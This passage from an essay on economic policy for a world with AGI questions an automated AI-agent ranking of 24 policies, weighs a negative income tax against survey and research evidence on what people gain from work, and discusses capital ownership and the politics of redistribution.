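independent ones. With 20 agents and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2, and no number of agents would bring it above 1.25. Copies of one model that have read the same economics would probably have highly correlated errors, even if each took on a different role.

Comparing many policies also tends to inflate the highest score. If all 24 were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would still be about two points above the true value. A policy that comes top should therefore have to do so again when other people repeat the exercise with different models, wording and weights for the criteria.

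Human experts could also score the policies without seeing the agents' answers. Another check would be to compare the agents' predictions with the results of past experiments. The US government ran four trials of negative income taxes between 1968 and 1982, and people in them worked somewhat less. But AI models have probably read about those trials, so predicting the results correctly wouldn't prove much. Correct predictions about trials whose results haven't been published would be better evidence.

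A negative income tax may still be a good idea. The case for it is easy to understand without the agents, because it pays people when their earnings fall for any reason and does little when their earnings don't fall. I would give that argument more weight than the policy's place in an automated ranking.

### What people get from work besides income

Even a well-funded negative income tax replaces only money. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, which More in Common ran with support from Google DeepMind. Some 81% of respondents were satisfied with their jobs.

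Jacobs sorted workers by what mainly motivates them. A third valued the work itself, for its purpose, the chance to learn or the contribution it makes. Another 23% valued the community, 17% the status, and 26% the pay and benefits. These shares were similar across income levels and between white-collar and blue-collar workers, which suggests that well-paid professionals are not the only people who would miss their work.

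Most people value something about work besides pay, but most would still leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, and many would accept less. Only 20% would stay even if offered 120% of their salary. The median income people would accept to leave was 80% of salary among those motivated by the work itself and 70% among those motivated by pay. That gap looks large partly because the survey offered incomes in steps of 10 percentage points. After adjustment for income, occupation and country, it was about two points, or five to six when Jacobs allowed for people who refused every offer.

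A negative income tax probably wouldn't cause many of them to quit. In the example above, someone who earns $15,000 has $21,000 after tax with the job and $12,000 without it. Quitting would leave them with 57% of their income, which is below the median price in either group. Someone who lost the job involuntarily would face the same drop, so the tax protects them only partly.

The survey asked about a voluntary choice, presumably made while most of a person's colleagues and friends kept working. Losing a job to AI would be different. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews what has happened to people who have already left work or have less need of it. Natural experiments with mass layoffs and plant closures indicate that losing a job harms mental health and life satisfaction, beyond the effect of lost income. The harm grows the longer a person is unemployed,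 though their day-to-day mood often holds up.

Retirees usually do well if they chose to retire. Unemployed people can also become happier when they reach retirement age, even though their income and routine stay the same. This suggests that part of the harm of unemployment comes from breaking a social norm that adults should work. If so, job losses that affect only some occupations could hurt each person more than losses that affect nearly everyone, because the norm would survive partial losses. Chan and colleagues expect such norms to persist in the short term.

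The great majority of lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. Jacobs found that most people would leave their jobs in return for their full salary, but they were asked to choose between the money and the job, while lottery winners can have both. A negative income tax is closer to the lottery, because someone who enjoys badly paid work can keep it and still receive the payment, though the tax can't bring back a job that no employer offers.

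Chan and colleagues conclude that payments such as a basic income are valuable but highly insufficient on their own. They suggest volunteering, civic roles and state jobs as other ways to provide what people get from work. The Gulf states have tried state jobs on a large scale. In 2001 most of them employed over 60% of their national labour force in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Such jobs can sustain wellbeing, but they can also make citizens unwilling to take ordinary work and leave them dependent on the state.

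### Who owns the gains

Dependence is also the main objection to relying on transfers. Chan and colleagues compare recipients to financially dependent spouses, who may be content but are less able to leave a bad relationship and are vulnerable if the support ends. Citizens who live on state payments can still vote, but they can no longer withhold their labour.

Giving people capital could leave them more secure than giving them income. Trammell and Ho warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people with little savings could be unable to support themselves if AGI took their jobs. They add that inequality could rise a great deal even if many well-paid jobs remained, because a larger share of income would go to capital. A stake in that capital would gain value as labour's income fell, so it would hedge against lost wages. But some people will sell their stakes early and be left with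 nothing if sales are allowed, while a ban on sales leaves much of the power with whoever manages the fund.

Acemoglu also has a political worry. When people say that AI models are misaligned with human objectives, he asks whose objectives they mean, since the wealth and influence of AI leaders have grown enormously. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* is similarly skeptical of the AI companies' plans for redistribution. It argues that people usually win social contracts by extracting them from the powerful, and that companies can't hand one down to a public that hasn't decided what it wants. It adds that nobody yet knows what an economy with AGI will look like.

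The least-regret approach is a reasonable answer to the uncertainty because it is meant to find policies that work in very different economies. It is a weaker answer to the political objection. Jacobs and Imas score policies on democratic empowerment, among other criteria, but that is different from letting voters choose them. Governments could present the same 24 policies and their likely costs to citizens' assemblies, and see whether people who would have to live under them also rank a negative income tax first.
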